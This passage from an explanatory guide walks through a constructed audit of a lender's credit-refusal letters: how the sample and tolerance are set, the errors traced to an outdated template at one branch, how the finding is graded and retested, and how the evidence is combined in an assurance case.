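| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% | About 202 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% | About 248 |

The lender set a tolerance of 5% before the audit, so only a sample with no errors can pass. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of letters are wrong, the auditor would need a sample of 299 letters with no errors. The tolerance is only for judging the control, so anyone who received a wrong letter is still owed a correct one.

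The auditor finds three letters with errors. All three come from the same branch, and all three applicants have low income, high debt and a missed payment. The branch never replaced its version 4.1 template, so the letters give the old deductions.

| Deduction (constructed case) | In the letter | In the scoring log |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 30 | 30 |
| High debt | 40 | 40 |
| Missed payment | 70 | 50 |
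| Low income and high debt together | None | 20 |
| **Total** | **140** | **140** |

The officer had compared only the totals. The old template gives the wrong total for any other combination of marks that leads to a refusal, and he had noticed and corrected those letters. In these letters the totals agreed, but each implied that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, which was true only under version 4.1.

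The overall error rate also understates the problem for these applicants. Only 12 of the 60 people in the sample had all three marks, and three of those 12 (25%) received false reasons. With so few letters, the true rate could be as high as 53%.

The lender has stored both the deductions and the letters, so a program can compare all 2,000 pairs and remove the uncertainty about the total. Sampling is still useful for checks that need a person, such as whether a payslip supports the income on the score sheet.

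Even if the auditor had found no errors, she would have learned nothing about whether the lender refused the right people. None of the 60 applicants got a loan, so nobody knows which of them would have repaid it. Angelova and colleagues faced a similar gap because they could observe the outcome they were studying only selectively. A lender can get some evidence by approving a small random share of applicants just below the threshold and tracking their repayments. It would also have to examine its approvals, because the auditor's sample contained only refusals.

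To test whether the lender treats people fairly, the auditor needs refusal and repayment rates for each group, and she should then look at the individual deductions behind any difference. A clean sample of letters isn't enough, because a letter may truthfully give low income as a reason even if the lender's income limit excludes far more women than men without predicting repayment any better. A sample of 60 would also probably include only about three members of a minority group that makes up 5% of refused applicants.

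### The finding, its grade and the retest

The auditor's report should let a reader who never saw the files understand what went wrong. Her finding in the constructed case might read:

> Some refusal letters give false reasons, and we grade this finding high. Every refusal letter must state the deductions that the scoring software applied, and no others. Three of 60 letters from October and November 2026 did not. We are 95% confident that the error rate for all 2,000 refusals is no higher than 12.4%, but the lender's tolerance is 5%. The errors occurred because one branch still used the template for version 4.1, and nobody is responsible for updating templates. The officer checked the total deduction but not each line, as the procedure requires. The letters wrongly implied that the applicants would have got a loan without the missed payment, so applicants may have spent time disputing it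 for no benefit. By 31 December, the head of credit will replace the template, compare all 2,000 letters with the scoring log and send corrected reasons to everyone affected. They will also make one person responsible for updating templates whenever the table changes.

The lender should define its severity grades before the audit, or managers will negotiate each one afterwards. "High" could mean that a control failed and people may have acted on false information. "Medium" could cover an isolated error with little effect on the applicant, and "low" a fault such as an outdated logo. AS 2201 similarly grades weaknesses in financial reporting controls by how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, whether or not one has happened.

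The grade should depend on the harm to applicants, because the control exists to give them true reasons. The head of credit might still ask for a lower grade because the letters did not cost the lender any money. But the cause also supports a high grade, since the same mistake could happen at any branch each time the lender changes its table.

The retest also needs a date and a standard for passing. The auditor could draw 60 new refusals from January and February 2027, after the lender has made its changes, and pass the control only if she finds no errors. She should also check every letter from the affected branch to an applicant with all three marks, because a random sample might contain very few of them.

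That still would not test the process for updating templates, unless the lender happened to change its table during those two months. She could ask the lender to install an invented version 4.3 on a test system and check whether the new deductions reach every branch's template.

### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

The lender now has evidence about individual explanations, the officers' checks and the scoring table. It can combine this evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Safety engineers have long used assurance cases. The hypothetical lender's main claim might be that refused applicants receive true reasons for decisions made under a sound rule, and can get mistakes corrected.

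| Supporting claim (constructed case) | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons match the model | Recalculated scores or, for a complex model, fidelity tests | The letter and the score come from different versions |
| Officers check every letter properly | The audit of 60 refusals | More errors than the lender tolerates |
| The rule predicts repayment | Repayment records for each deduction | A deduction with no relation to defaults |
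| The rule treats groups fairly | Refusal and repayment rates for each group | A difference that repayment does not justify |
| Reviewers correct mistakes | The test with 40 invented files | Too many missed errors |

The first claim is about explanations, and the others are mostly about control. The main claim depends on all of them, so a good result for one cannot make up for a failure in another. After the audit, the lender can no longer claim that officers check letters properly, so it has to withdraw the main claim until the control passes its retest, even if the fidelity test results are perfect.

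Individual cases should also inform the argument that the controls work. If the applicant proves that her debt payments were really €640, the lender has to correct its decision. It should also record that its controls missed the error, and find out whether the same credit agency has supplied other outdated figures.

An assurance case can mislead if its author leaves out a claim that is hard to support. A lender that has never compared its decisions across groups could omit the row on fairness, and the table would still look complete. Someone who did not write the case should check for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

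Stock reasons are one of the most common weaknesses. A lender chooses from a short printed list, so its denial letters look specific without describing what the model did. *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023) reports guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that lenders using AI often cannot rely on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms. The bureau returned to the subject in its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), which covers examinations of lenders that use credit scoring models. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the bureau expected lenders to test and validate their reasons rigorously. An auditor can start by counting how often each reason appears in the letters. If 70% of letters cite "insufficient income" but only 30% of score sheets contain an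 income deduction, many of the letters are wrong.

Another common failure is to retrain a model and leave its documents unchanged. Kroll and colleagues point out that some models update after every decision, so any description of the rule is out of date as soon as it is published. Most lenders retrain less often, but their validation report, staff guide and letter template may still describe three different versions of the model. The auditor can compare the version and date on each document with the model in use. She should also check the content, because someone may have changed only the date.

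Lenders also offer descriptions as proof. A policy that requires officers to check every letter does not show that they did so, and a supplier's brochure does not show that its model is accurate. Kroll and colleagues warn that even a mathematical proof that software meets its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or sensible. For each document, the auditor can ask whether it would look any different if the control had failed. The constructed lender's 60 letters would differ depending on whether its officers checked every line or only the totals, but its written procedure would be the same in both cases.
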